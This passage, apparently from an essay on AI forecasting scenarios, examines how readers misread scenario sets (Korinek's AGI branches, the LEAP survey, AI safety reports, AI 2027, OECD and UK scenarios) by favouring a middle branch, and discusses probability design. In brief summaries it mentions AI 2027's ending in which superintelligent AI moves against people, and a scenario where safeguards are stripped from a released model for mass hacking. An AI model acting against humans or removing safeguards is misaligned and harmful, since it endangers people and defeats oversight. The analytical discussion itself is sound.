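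Korinek soon changed the wording. In *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, which trains public officials, he lists the scenarios as business as usual, "AGI within 20 years" and "AGI within 3-5 years", each still with a probability above 10 percent. The list has no baseline. The two AGI scenarios also now overlap, because AGI that arrives within five years also arrives within 20, unless the reader remembers that one is meant to be gradual. The 20 years run from October 2024 to 2044, but someone who remembers "20 years" and forgets the date of the talk will expect AGI a year later with each year that passes.

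Korinek helped organise an IMF workshop in December 2025, which Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues describe in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Participants worked through two five-year scenarios, both of which assume that AI's abilities improve rapidly. In one, regulation, infrastructure and slow-moving organisations hold back its use. In the other, called "runaway diffusion", businesses adopt it quickly and workers lose their jobs sooner.

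The first of these scenarios is again called the baseline, although Barhoumi and colleagues write that there is no single baseline AI future that policymakers can assume. With two scenarios there is no middle one, so any reader who treats this baseline as the IMF's forecast does so because of its label. Workshop participants also heard that parts of the technology industry now considered 8 to 10 years a conservative estimate for AGI, at most half the 20 years in Korinek's 2023 baseline.

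### The moderate scenario for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. According to the institute's November 2025 launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23 percent and the slow one 28 percent, which leaves 49 percent for the moderate one.

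If the experts had treated all three scenarios alike, each would have received about 33 percent. The moderate scenario's extra 16 points could come from a tendency to favor the middle option, or the experts could think moderate progress is more likely. The way the institute asked the question gives several other reasons for a large middle share.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the survey for requiring respondents to choose one of the three scenarios. The institute acknowledged that someone might expect slow progress in some abilities and fast progress in others, and asked for the scenario that fit best overall. For a person with such mixed expectations, that will often be the moderate one. For example, if AI in 2030 outcompetes every software engineer but has developed no cancer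 cures, it falls short of the rapid scenario but goes well beyond the slow one. Many experts would therefore call this outcome moderate, though programmers might disagree.

A commenter on the launch post pointed out that the institute had reported the figures as the chance that each scenario would happen, when at most they gave the chance that it would be the best match. The institute agreed to correct this. The commenter also suspected that the figures weren't probabilities at all, because the question asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in December 2030.

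The second point changes what 49 percent means, because an expert's answer can reflect expected disagreement over labels as well as uncertainty about AI progress. One expert might be sure how AI will develop but expect the panel to disagree about what to call it, with a quarter choosing slow, half moderate and a quarter rapid. She would answer 25, 50 and 25. Another expert would give the same answer if she thought everyone would agree in 2030 but didn't know which scenario they would choose, and gave the three scenarios those same chances.

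Experts may lean toward the middle when they predict their colleagues' choices, as Valenzuela and Raghubir's shoppers did when they thought about other people's tastes. An expert who assumes that her colleagues avoid extremes might raise her estimate of how many choose the moderate scenario, whatever she believes about AI. But she would be right to do so if they do avoid extremes, since the question is about them.

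Other results from the panel suggest that most of the experts' caution about the rapid scenario comes from careful thought. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Many of those forecasts were dates, percentages or test scores, so there was no middle scenario to choose. Experts who answered these questions cautiously had good reason to give the rapid scenario a low share too. The panel also wrote 1.7 million words explaining its forecasts, which makes it unlikely that its members chose the middle scenario out of habit.

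This explains the 23 percent better than it explains why the moderate scenario scored so much higher than the slow one. The average also doesn't show what individual experts thought. An average of 49 percent could come from a panel in which nearly everyone answered about 50, or one in which half answered 80 and the other half 18. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all the questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts.

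The experts as a group gave 49 percent to "moderate progress" and 51 percent to the slower and faster scenarios combined, so a reader who takes the moderate scenario as the panel's forecast ignores more than half of its answer. To find out how much of the 49 percent is due to the scenario's middle position, the Forecasting Research Institute could add a scenario faster than the rapid one for a random half of the panel and see whether support shifted from moderate to rapid. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public when they expected the rapid scenario to arrive, a question that doesn't require comparing three branches.

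### "Slow, rapid or extremely rapid"

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on AI's abilities and risks for policymakers, without recommending specific policies. It began as a project of the governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes three possible paces of future AI progress. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), repeats the wording that experts "variously support the possibility" of AI advancing "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly".

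The middle term here is "rapidly", so a reader who prefers moderate language won't find a moderate option. The 2025 edition uses the same word for recent progress, which suggests that the middle pace was roughly the pace at which AI was already advancing. It gives no dates or probabilities for the three branches. Elsewhere it says that advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid", a continuous range in which readers would have to construct a middle themselves.

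In the executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy might slow it, and AI systems that speed up AI research might accelerate it. Only the middle branch needs no special cause, so it is an easy default for someone who has read just the summary.

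The document's main text contains four scenarios from the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The summary combines the first two as "slow or plateau", so "continue" becomes the second of three scenarios instead of the third of four. Summary writers have to save space, but this grouping creates a single middle branch that the original set doesn't have. Officials are more likely to read the summary than the main text.

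The "current rates" in a middle branch can also change. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take people 30 minutes, and that this task length had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach about 5 hours in two years. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months for tasks that AI completes with 50 percent reliability. At that rate, the 80 percent measure would reach about 50 hours in the same two years. An official who adopted the middle branch in February 2026 would have had to decide by November whether "current rates" meant the old rate or the new one.

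Bengio and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three paces and call all four of the OECD's scenarios plausible. For the fast branch, they do cite a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median expert put it at 20 percent and the median superforecaster at 8 percent. Readers interested in acceleration could start from those numbers, but they appear several pages after the summary, and Bengio and colleagues give nothing comparable for a slowdown.

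Later summaries mostly kept the full range. The UK Government repeated all three paces when it summarised the interim edition. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2026) does the same for the newest edition, and cites the uncertainty as a reason for developers and policymakers to adopt suitable risk management. Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm, lists the four scenarios from the main text. None of these summaries presents continued progress as the forecast. However, a civil servant condensing an official document has good reason to copy a short list in full, so the summaries are weak evidence of which pace their readers later remember.

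### Richard Jones and the consensus in the middle

In *The economic impact of AI*, a post on his blog Soft Machines with market figures up to May 2025, the physicist Richard Jones describes three scenarios for AI's effect on the economy rather than its arrival date. They are an "intelligence explosion", a middle scenario called "Excel in prose" and a "crash and burn".

In the explosion scenario, AI improves itself and speeds up work in the physical world through automated laboratories and new kinds of computer hardware. Whoever controls it first gains unprecedented economic and political power. In the middle scenario, language models do for writing what spreadsheets did for arithmetic. Businesses adapt slowly, and productivity growth might double, returning to its 1990s level, while biology and medicine gain useful tools but no shortcuts. In the crash scenario, AI proves unreliable, competition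 destroys the profits investors expected, and a huge financial bubble bursts, though people eventually find useful applications for the technology.

The set is therefore only loosely ordered. The middle scenario and the crash both end with AI that is useful but not transformative, and they differ mainly in how much money investors lose. A bank would see these as opposite outcomes, while a hospital deciding whether to buy software that takes meeting notes might treat them as nearly the same.

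Jones doesn't openly favour the middle scenario. He gives no probabilities, describes himself as "deeply uncertain", and says his main aim is to examine what different people assume, because those assumptions affect what they do. People who expect an explosion will want to put all available resources into AI and may see ordinary science as obsolete. Those who expect the middle scenario will spend on training workers and spreading the technology while continuing to fund research.

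But Jones also says who believes each scenario. He describes the explosion as a fairly conservative version of what Silicon Valley thinks and the crash as "definitely a contrarian scenario". He says the middle one is close to a consensus among economists and policymakers outside the AI business, citing a US National Academies report as an example. A civil servant who trusts the Academies more than technology executives or contrarians therefore has a reason to choose the middle one, regardless of the order in which Jones lists the scenarios.

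How good a reason this is depends on how well those economists judge AI. Their distance from the industry protects them from its incentives to exaggerate, but they may also learn of new abilities later. Jones doesn't take a side. He ends by warning against treating technological progress as a single fixed track, and a reader who takes away only the consensus view misses the purpose of the exercise.

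### *AI 2027* as a prediction of 2027

The clearest record of readers misreading an AI scenario comes from *AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025, which has no slow or medium branch. It follows one fast timeline until late 2027, then splits into two endings that start from the same dates, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down.

When AI 2027 was published in April 2025, the year in its title was one year earlier than lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI and four years earlier than co-author Eli Lifland's. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, according to a history the AI Futures Project later compiled, and he moved it to 2028 in February. Lifland's median was 2038 when the team started its first draft in January 2024, and it had come down to 2031 by publication.

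The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year and, according to Astral Codex Ten, "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland told AXRP that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it. The team also wanted specific hypotheses that people could argue with, even though a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true.

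Readers had some excuse for taking the story as a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", although they also called the scenario one of many possible futures. They describe the change during 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses people at everything, as "roughly our median guess". The guess is about how long the change takes, which they thought could be up to five times faster or slower, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a guess about the year. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called the story the future that "seems most likely to us", then added that the real one would probably differ in many ways.

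These statements are compatible, because the most likely detailed story can still be very unlikely when there are so many others. But a listener has to keep both statements in mind, and the shorter version, that experts predict superhuman AI in 2027, is much easier to repeat.

Some journalists changed the predicted event as well as the degree of confidence. Inc's headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the scenario, AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028 and could move against people as early as 2030 if its goals conflict with theirs. In the other ending, humans stay in control. The headline reported the worse outcome and dated it about three years too early, to the year in the scenario's title.

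Besides the articles that overstated its confidence, the AI Futures Project found several newspapers that treated the default output of its new forecasting website as Kokotajlo's view. The default settings were actually Lifland's, as noted in a corner of the page. The team has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default, which seems wiser because journalists may not read the note.

Over the rest of 2025, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts moved away from the 2027 in the title, reaching the end of 2030 for Kokotajlo and the start of 2035 for Lifland by January 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the change from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75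 percent. In November, AI was five months ahead of the scenario as measured by the speed-up that led Lifland and colleagues to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

The date that journalists wrongly attributed to the team in 2025 is close to the team's own forecast from late 2026, though that forecast is for one milestone and is very uncertain. The original reports were still inaccurate, but if the November forecast is right, an official who misread *AI 2027* will have timed their preparations better than one who relied on Korinek's baseline of 2043. Readers had taken an outer scenario as the forecast, as they did with the climate pathway RCP8.5, but planning for it may have been less of a mistake this time.

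### Documented cases of the middle

A documented case of a reader taking the middle branch as the forecast would be easy to recognise. For example, a newspaper might report that Korinek predicts AGI in 2043, or a ministry might cite the safety report and budget only for progress at current rates. None of the writers who cite these four sets does this. *AI 2027* has at least three documented cases of false confidence, in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror, but all three concern a fast scenario.

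Only three of the citations are of a set with three branches: AI Frontiers on Korinek, and the British and Australian governments on the safety report. None of them singles out the middle branch. If half of all writers did, three picked at random would still all avoid it one time in eight. These three were not picked at random, since the two governments were preparing official summaries and the AI Frontiers writer was looking for extremes. The three citations contradict McKinsey's "always", but they don't show that the habit is rare.

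Citations also reveal little about belief or planning. An official who plans around the safety report's middle pace need never cite it.

The suspicion that a branch's middle position influences readers is strongest for Korinek's 2023 set, where the middle branch was also the baseline and had a definite date. It is weaker for the safety report, because many people would expect present trends to continue even if they hadn't read it, and for Jones, whose middle scenario describes what many economists already believed. The panel's 49 percent is the only measured preference for a middle branch among the four sets. Experts gave this figure when asked to divide 100 percent among three descriptions, and most of it may well reflect their honest view of AI.

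## Designs that leave no single middle branch

Readers can't mistake the middle branch for the forecast if a set has no middle branch. Authors can try to avoid one by writing an even number of branches (sometimes only two), splitting the middle branch into two versions, or making the branches differ in kind. Two public bodies and a think tank have published AI scenarios along these lines since 2023. None reports testing whether its design changes what readers take as the forecast, but a few records show what users did with the scenarios.

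### Four paces of progress

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, published four scenarios for AI in 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes worlds in which progress stalls at about the level of 2025, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates until AI matches people at most or all cognitive abilities.

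Each of the four scenarios has a summary, arguments for and against, two variants and a historical parallel. The parallel for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which stopped rising around 1960, and the one for continued progress is the steady growth in the power of computer chips. No scenario has a much longer story or a label such as "baseline", so readers have less reason to favour one for its presentation.

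Hobbs and colleagues don't explain why they wrote four scenarios. The IPCC said it chose an even number to avoid suggesting a central case, but the OECD may have written four simply because its experts and evidence suggested four different paces.

"Continues" could still serve as the default, because it extends the present trend. For each scenario, Hobbs and colleagues estimate the longest software task AI could complete by mid-2030 with a 50 percent success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. This length had been doubling about every seven months, and if it keeps doing so, it reaches 24 days of 24 hours each. The other three estimates each need an assumption about how the trend will change. In "stalls", the length doubles once more and stops at about 4 hours. In "slows", each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before, and the length reaches 2 days. In "accelerates",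 each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and the length passes a month, where Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating.

"Continues" ranks third of four, so a reader who adopts it is probably guided by the trend, not by its position. But it is close to the centre by level of ability. Hobbs and colleagues score each scenario from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity and handling physical objects. The totals are 22 for "stalls", 26 for "slows", 33 for "continues" and 43 for "accelerates", and the halfway point between the lowest and highest is 32.5. Adding up such different abilities is crude, but it shows that a set with an even number of branches can still include one that looks moderate.

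Readers also have a better reason to favour the inner two scenarios, "slows" and "continues". The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed gave expectations for 2030 that matched these two, though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The listed interview questions are about AI's future abilities and don't offer a choice between scenarios, so a scenario's position in the set probably didn't influence the experts' answers. A reader who concludes that the experts expected something between those two scenarios is right.

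A set of four scenarios can also gain a middle branch when events overtake one of them. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. By the time they published in February 2026, METR's estimate for software tasks had reached about 12 hours, three times the figure for "stalls" in 2030. AI progress could still stall at this higher level, but a reader who rules out "stalls" as already wrong has three branches left, with "continues" in the middle.

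That reader would soon have to reconsider "continues" too. By November 2026, public models could complete tasks up to 27 hours long on a new, harder set of tasks. At the faster doubling rate METR reported that month, the length would reach 24 days in early 2028, more than two years earlier than in "continues".

The clearest evidence from users concerns the number of branches. According to the OECD's web page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the work contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose executive summary reduced the four scenarios to three. The report's writers were unusually well-informed users, since Hobbs and colleagues thank several of them for discussions and input. Shortening the set was enough to give it a middle branch, whether or not they misunderstood it.

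### Two versions of the middle pace

The UK Government Office for Science gave the middle pace two different outcomes in its June 2026 scenarios. AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios, continues in two, and takes off in one.

The method dates from the office's first set, written in 2023. Officials identified five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that were important and hard to predict, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. They compared every outcome with every other and removed implausible or contradictory combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

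For 2026, the office separated job losses from the adoption of AI, which made six uncertainties, and updated the evidence and the extremes. Six factors with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations, but the office mostly rewrote its earlier scenarios. It merged two of them and added a new one, Augmented Growth. It then placed each scenario on a scale from 1 to 5 for every uncertainty:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
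|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have almost the same AI, which matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most tasks, new jobs appear, unemployment stays stable and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, companies replace workers quickly, only half of those displaced find new jobs, and much of the profit goes abroad. A finance ministry that adopts "continued progress" as its forecast must still decide whether to expect rising wages or recession-level unemployment.

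Which scenario falls in the middle also depends on how the reader ranks them. An employment official who ranks the scenarios by job losses will find Open Frontier in the middle, although AI progress slows in that scenario. Someone who ranks them by capability gets a tie between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy.

But Augmented Growth is third in the office's list of five scenarios, so a reader drawn to the middle of the list would settle on what is probably the most comfortable future. The office added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It is moderate only in its pace. It scores 5, the top of the scale, for both security and cooperation, although the office describes international cooperation on AI as increasingly fragmented in its own evidence. Researchers who adopted IS92a as a moderate emissions scenario ran a similar risk.

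Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, so either could come first. The office could easily check whether the order matters by swapping the two for half of a group of officials, then asking everyone how likely each scenario is. If officials rated each of the two as more likely when it came third, its place in the list would be the cause.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), written in 2023, had a less obvious middle scenario than the 2026 set, and a much less pleasant one. Its five scenarios have capability scores of 5, 4, 3, 5 and 1 in the order listed, so they don't run from slow to fast. The third in the list is AI "Wild West", in which many groups run moderately capable systems, and tools for malicious use spread. If the scenarios are ranked by capability, the middle one is AI Disrupts the Workforce. Officials left out any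 largely benign scenario because most experts they consulted thought that government would have to act to control the risks. The 2026 set is more balanced, but it is also easier to read as a progression with a reassuring scenario in the middle.

The public may not find that centre convincing. A research company discussed the 2023 scenarios with a small group and found that people could imagine the risks more easily than the opportunities. This is only indirect evidence about Augmented Growth, because none of the scenarios they discussed was benign.

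An annex to the 2026 set describes the three paces of progress without the five stories, and the Government Office for Science says that policy teams can use these descriptions in isolation. A team that does so loses the second dimension and has one slow, one middle and one fast branch, instead of two versions of the middle. The annex is useful to a team that wants to write its own scenarios for schools or transport, but it would be safer with an instruction to write at least two for the middle pace.

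The best record of someone using the scenarios is a case study by staff at the Department of Health and Social Care. They selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and treated high AI capability as a "baseline assumption" instead of an uncertainty. They thought the question for health policy was how Britain would use and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist. They extended the scenarios further into the future and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others.

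These officials dropped the slow end and kept three scenarios that differ in who benefits from AI and how well people control it, rather than taking the middle as their forecast. Recent progress partly justifies this, but they also lost a useful test. In Slow Burn, public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare, and a health service that had spent heavily on AI might regret it. The office presents this case as an example to follow, so these officials may have used the scenarios more carefully than is usual.

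Readers who want a forecast can find part of one outside the scenarios. The office treats the scenarios' likelihood as out of scope, but one of its key findings is that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the most advanced AI. This counts against Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete. Using such statements to judge the scenarios would be more sensible than choosing one by its position in the set.

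### Different stories and different endings

The third design gives each branch its own cause and actors, which makes the branches harder to rank. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations' project *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, has five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and remains useful but narrow. In Big AI, a few companies sell capable AI agents and dominate the market. The other three are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

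The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the United States, the EU, China and others have signed a binding safety agreement. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry reviewed drafts between September 2024 and April 2025.

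The team didn't choose the stories for their likelihood. For example, it left out worlds in which anyone can download a powerful AI model and nobody misuses it on a large scale, because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered such worlds unlikely. The five scenarios therefore don't evenly sample a range of expected outcomes, and a reader has no reason to look for the most probable one in the middle.

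The Plateau scenario follows the industry until mid-2027, when an invented company called FrontierAI is betting on a very large training run, and then splits into two endings. In the first, the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, but people have time to adapt, and cheap AI tools spread widely. In the second, the run succeeds. A rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, a research group removes its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking that overwhelms shops and local governments. A reader who expects Plateau still doesn't know whether to prepare for a calm few years or for constant cyberattacks. The result of the training run would give a planner an early sign of which ending was approaching.

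The scenarios can still be ranked, because the team also estimated how quickly the computing power used for the largest training run would grow. The starting rate is 2.5 times per year in Plateau, 3 times in Big AI, 3.25 times in both Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 times in Take-off. The middle value, 3.25, belongs to two nearly opposite scenarios, one of negotiation and one of rivalry between the United States and China, so the ranking doesn't produce a single forecast. Even so, a reader could settle on Big AI, where the team describes progress in automating AI research as "steady, moderate".

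The reviewers' comments are weak evidence that readers look for milder versions of a story. The first draft of Arms Race ended in acute conflict. Some reviewers thought countries might instead act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry, so the team added this as a second ending. But the reviewers may simply have been right about how governments behave, and the team kept the harsher ending.

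Readers given two endings may remember only one. Inc's headline about *AI 2027* mentioned only the worse of its two. A set can also be too long. Wack thought that six scenarios were far too many for Shell's managers, and the Centre for Future Generations asks policymakers to keep track of ten endings. Those who read only one or two may remember just the ones they happened to open.

The team considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because they wanted readers to think about the decisions that lead to each future. They do say that scenarios without major disruption are unlikely and that there is no business-as-usual scenario, which removes one popular default, the future in which little changes.

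The OECD, British and Centre for Future Generations sets also share some authors and advisers. Hobbs is the OECD set's lead author, advised on the 2026 British one and contributed to the Centre's. If all three include a slowdown and a rapid acceleration, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that these are the right possibilities than it would be if three independent teams had written them.

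### Only two branches

If the institute published only its 2029 and 2050 branches, readers could still take a midpoint between them, as they could with Shell's two energy scenarios. They might also favor one date or the other depending on the latest news, much as Goodwin and colleagues' participants appeared to shift with the latest demand figure.

A pair is safer if its branches differ on something with no obvious halfway point. The two endings of Plateau would make a reasonable pair on their own, because hackers either get hold of a powerful model without safeguards or they don't. An official can still average the preparations. Suppose a hospital needs £10 million of protection if the wave of hacking comes and £2 million if it doesn't. Splitting the difference gives £6 million. If the more expensive protection works only when complete, this plan fails in the first case and wastes £4 million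 in the second. The official would do better to buy the cheaper protection now and arrange to add the rest quickly if warning signs appear, or to buy full protection now if adding it later would take too long.

The institute could stop readers from averaging the dates by giving both branches the same one. For example, AI could arrive in 2035 in both, with a few companies controlling it in one branch and thousands of groups running it in the other. Readers would then compare the two kinds of world, but they would have even more reason to cite 2035 as the forecast because it would be the only date they saw.

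Two branches also leave out readers with moderate expectations, who may reject the whole set, as Wack warned. Someone who expects AI around 2038 may dismiss 2029 as hype and 2050 as complacency. A two-branch set probably suits a workshop best, where a facilitator can ask participants to plan for each branch and object when they start averaging the two.

### No clear answer to "when?"

The OECD and British sets avoid competing arrival dates by describing what AI will be like in a fixed year, 2030, instead of when it will reach a certain level. This suits an official who wants to know whether a rule would work under several conditions, and the health department's staff could do their work without an arrival date. But it gives little help to an official who has to schedule something.

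In the 2026 British set, AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks appears only in Take-Off, from 2029. In the other four scenarios it hasn't arrived by 2030, and the short outlooks to 2040 give no date for it. In Slow Burn, it may need fundamentally new kinds of AI, while in Transformation Economy, sudden breakthroughs could be close. A ministry can't tell from these scenarios whether to be ready by 2035 or by 2050.

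Readers who need a date may work one out from whatever numbers they can find. In an annex, Hobbs and colleagues note that the 10 percent speed-up behind "accelerates" is fairly arbitrary. If each doubling came 30 percent faster than the last, AI would reach that scenario's level in 2027 instead of 2030. With a 3 percent speed-up it would get there in 2034, and with none in 2037. The calculation shows how much depends on one assumption, but it also gives readers four dates, which they can narrow to the early 2030s by discarding the earliest and latest.

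They may also construct probabilities by drifting towards equal shares, as Fox and Clemen described. A reader who does this with the five British scenarios gives Take-Off 20 percent, but with the three paces in the annex, the same reader gives that future 33 percent. The difference could change the plan for the ministry with safeguards to maintain. Being ready by 2029 is cheaper than being ready by 2035 if the loss from being unprepared exceeds the cost of 24 years of maintenance at a probability of 20 percent, or 12 years at one third. If the loss equals 20 years of maintenance, an official who counts scenarios will wait until 2035, while one who counts paces will prepare for 2029, although both have read the same document.

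## Designs that keep a central date and say what it means

Authors can publish probabilities, either for each branch or as a curve, so that readers don't have to infer them by counting branches. They can also test plans against delays to one main scenario, or list signs that would show which branch is coming true. Readers may still remember the central date, but they will have something to check it against.

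### The dispute over climate probabilities

The IPCC's writers attached no probabilities to the emissions scenarios they published in 2000. In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider and two of the writers argued about this in the journal Nature.

Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, uses the usual definition of risk, probability multiplied by consequences. He argues that a politician who must weigh global warming against housing, health research and clean water needs to know the odds as well as the possible damage. A collision with a ten-kilometre asteroid would be a catastrophe, but governments don't put it first because the chance is about 1 in 100 million a year. He adds that if scientists won't estimate the odds of each climate scenario, politicians will have to guess what scientists think those odds are.

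The scenario writers called their six main scenarios "equally sound", but denied that this meant equally likely. Schneider used to ask his audiences whether B1, a world of egalitarian sharing, was more probable than A1FI, a world of personal gain that burns a lot of fossil fuel. Out of thousands of people, no more than half a dozen ever said yes. His question was leading, and a show of hands is weaker evidence than a careful survey of experts. He also reports, without giving numbers, that many people considered A1B the most likely scenario. Its energy mix lies between those of two other scenarios, so this is some evidence that people believed in a middle scenario as well as using it.

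Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied for the scenario writers in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes, "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Nakicenovic later developed the objection with the decision researcher Robert Lempert and others. Their paper, *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), describes climate policy as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. Experts' probabilities may then describe the world badly and lead governments to concentrate their resources too narrowly. Officials will also tend to believe whichever probabilities suit their existing priorities.

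Lempert and colleagues propose starting from the plan instead. An analyst tests a plan in thousands of simulated futures, finds the ones where it does badly, and works out how likely those futures would have to be for another plan to be better. The ministry with safeguards to maintain could do this without a computer. Being ready by 2029 has a lower expected loss than being ready by 2035 if the chance of AI in 2029 is above 6/(L + 6), where L is the loss from being unprepared, measured in years of maintenance. When L is 100, the threshold is about 6 percent, so an official who puts the chance at 10 percent and one who puts it at 40 percent should both choose 2029. When L is 20, the threshold is about 23 percent, and the officials need to settle their disagreement because their estimates lead to different choices.

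The method shows when probabilities matter, but it can't always replace them. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that analysts still make subjective choices about which models and plans to include. They also think ordinary probabilities are probably more useful when the science is well understood or there are few ways to hedge.

Schneider was right that people would supply missing probabilities themselves. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, many users of the 2000 scenarios assumed the probabilities they needed, for example by counting scenarios or treating every value in the range as equally likely. The program's reviewers found the case for publishing probabilities strongest when a set's main output is a single quantity, and weakest when the scenarios are complex stories. The 2000 scenarios began as stories, but most users took only the emissions figures. A timeline set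 is closer to the single-quantity case because its branches differ mainly in a date.

The argument resumed in 2020, when Hausfather and Peters recommended assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Climate change*, replied that a single set of best estimates could give decision-makers false certainty and lead to costly adjustments if the world developed unexpectedly.

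People can also change the future in response to a forecast. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider such responses largely impossible to predict, and conclude that "the jury is still out" on whether probabilities help. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program replies that the problem is serious only if a forecast strongly influences its readers and they strongly influence the outcome. That is unlikely for global emissions but more plausible for AI, where a few companies and governments have considerable control. If a forecast of 2029 persuaded them to slow down, AI would arrive later than forecast. Authors can partly address this problem by stating a condition, as Lifland and colleagues did when they forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

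### Whether "plausible" avoids the problem

Many scenario planners ask for plausible futures because they think asking for probable ones would keep people too close to past experience. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this in a simulated planning exercise about either further waves of coronavirus in the UK or the British housing market. The researchers asked participants for extreme values of outcomes such as the number of deaths, telling some to give values that were still probable, others values that were still plausible, and others surprising values.

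The "probable" and "plausible" groups gave values that did not differ significantly, and a follow-up analysis found that participants interpreted the two words similarly. The "surprising" group gave more extreme values. The participants were building scenarios, not reading them, so this is indirect evidence about readers. But it suggests that calling branches plausible is not enough on its own to stop readers from thinking about how likely they are. An institute that asked its own experts for the earliest and latest plausible dates may also have got too narrow a range. It could instead ask them which dates would surprise them.

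Despite these results, Derbyshire and colleagues don't side with Schneider. They worry that people will dismiss an extreme outcome because someone gave it a low probability on weak evidence. Any probability should therefore come with a statement of how strong the evidence for it is.

People tend to find a story more probable as it gains detail, although each added detail can only make it less likely. Detail also makes it harder to imagine other routes to the same outcome. If the institute wrote forty pages about 2029 and gave no probability, readers could overestimate the chance of that particular story and overlook other ways for AI to arrive just as early.

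### One line under three branches

The institute could print this line below its three branches: "We give a 30 percent chance that AI reaches this level by the end of 2031, 40 percent from 2032 to 2042, and 30 percent later or never." The line uses ranges of years because the chance that AI reaches this level in exactly 2035 is small. The boundaries between the ranges are roughly halfway between the branches' dates.

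Opponents of probabilities object that nobody can say where one complex scenario ends and the next begins. Dates are easy to separate, but a probability based on them covers only when AI arrives. AI could arrive in 2034 in a world that otherwise resembles the 2029 branch, and the 40 percent would include that outcome.

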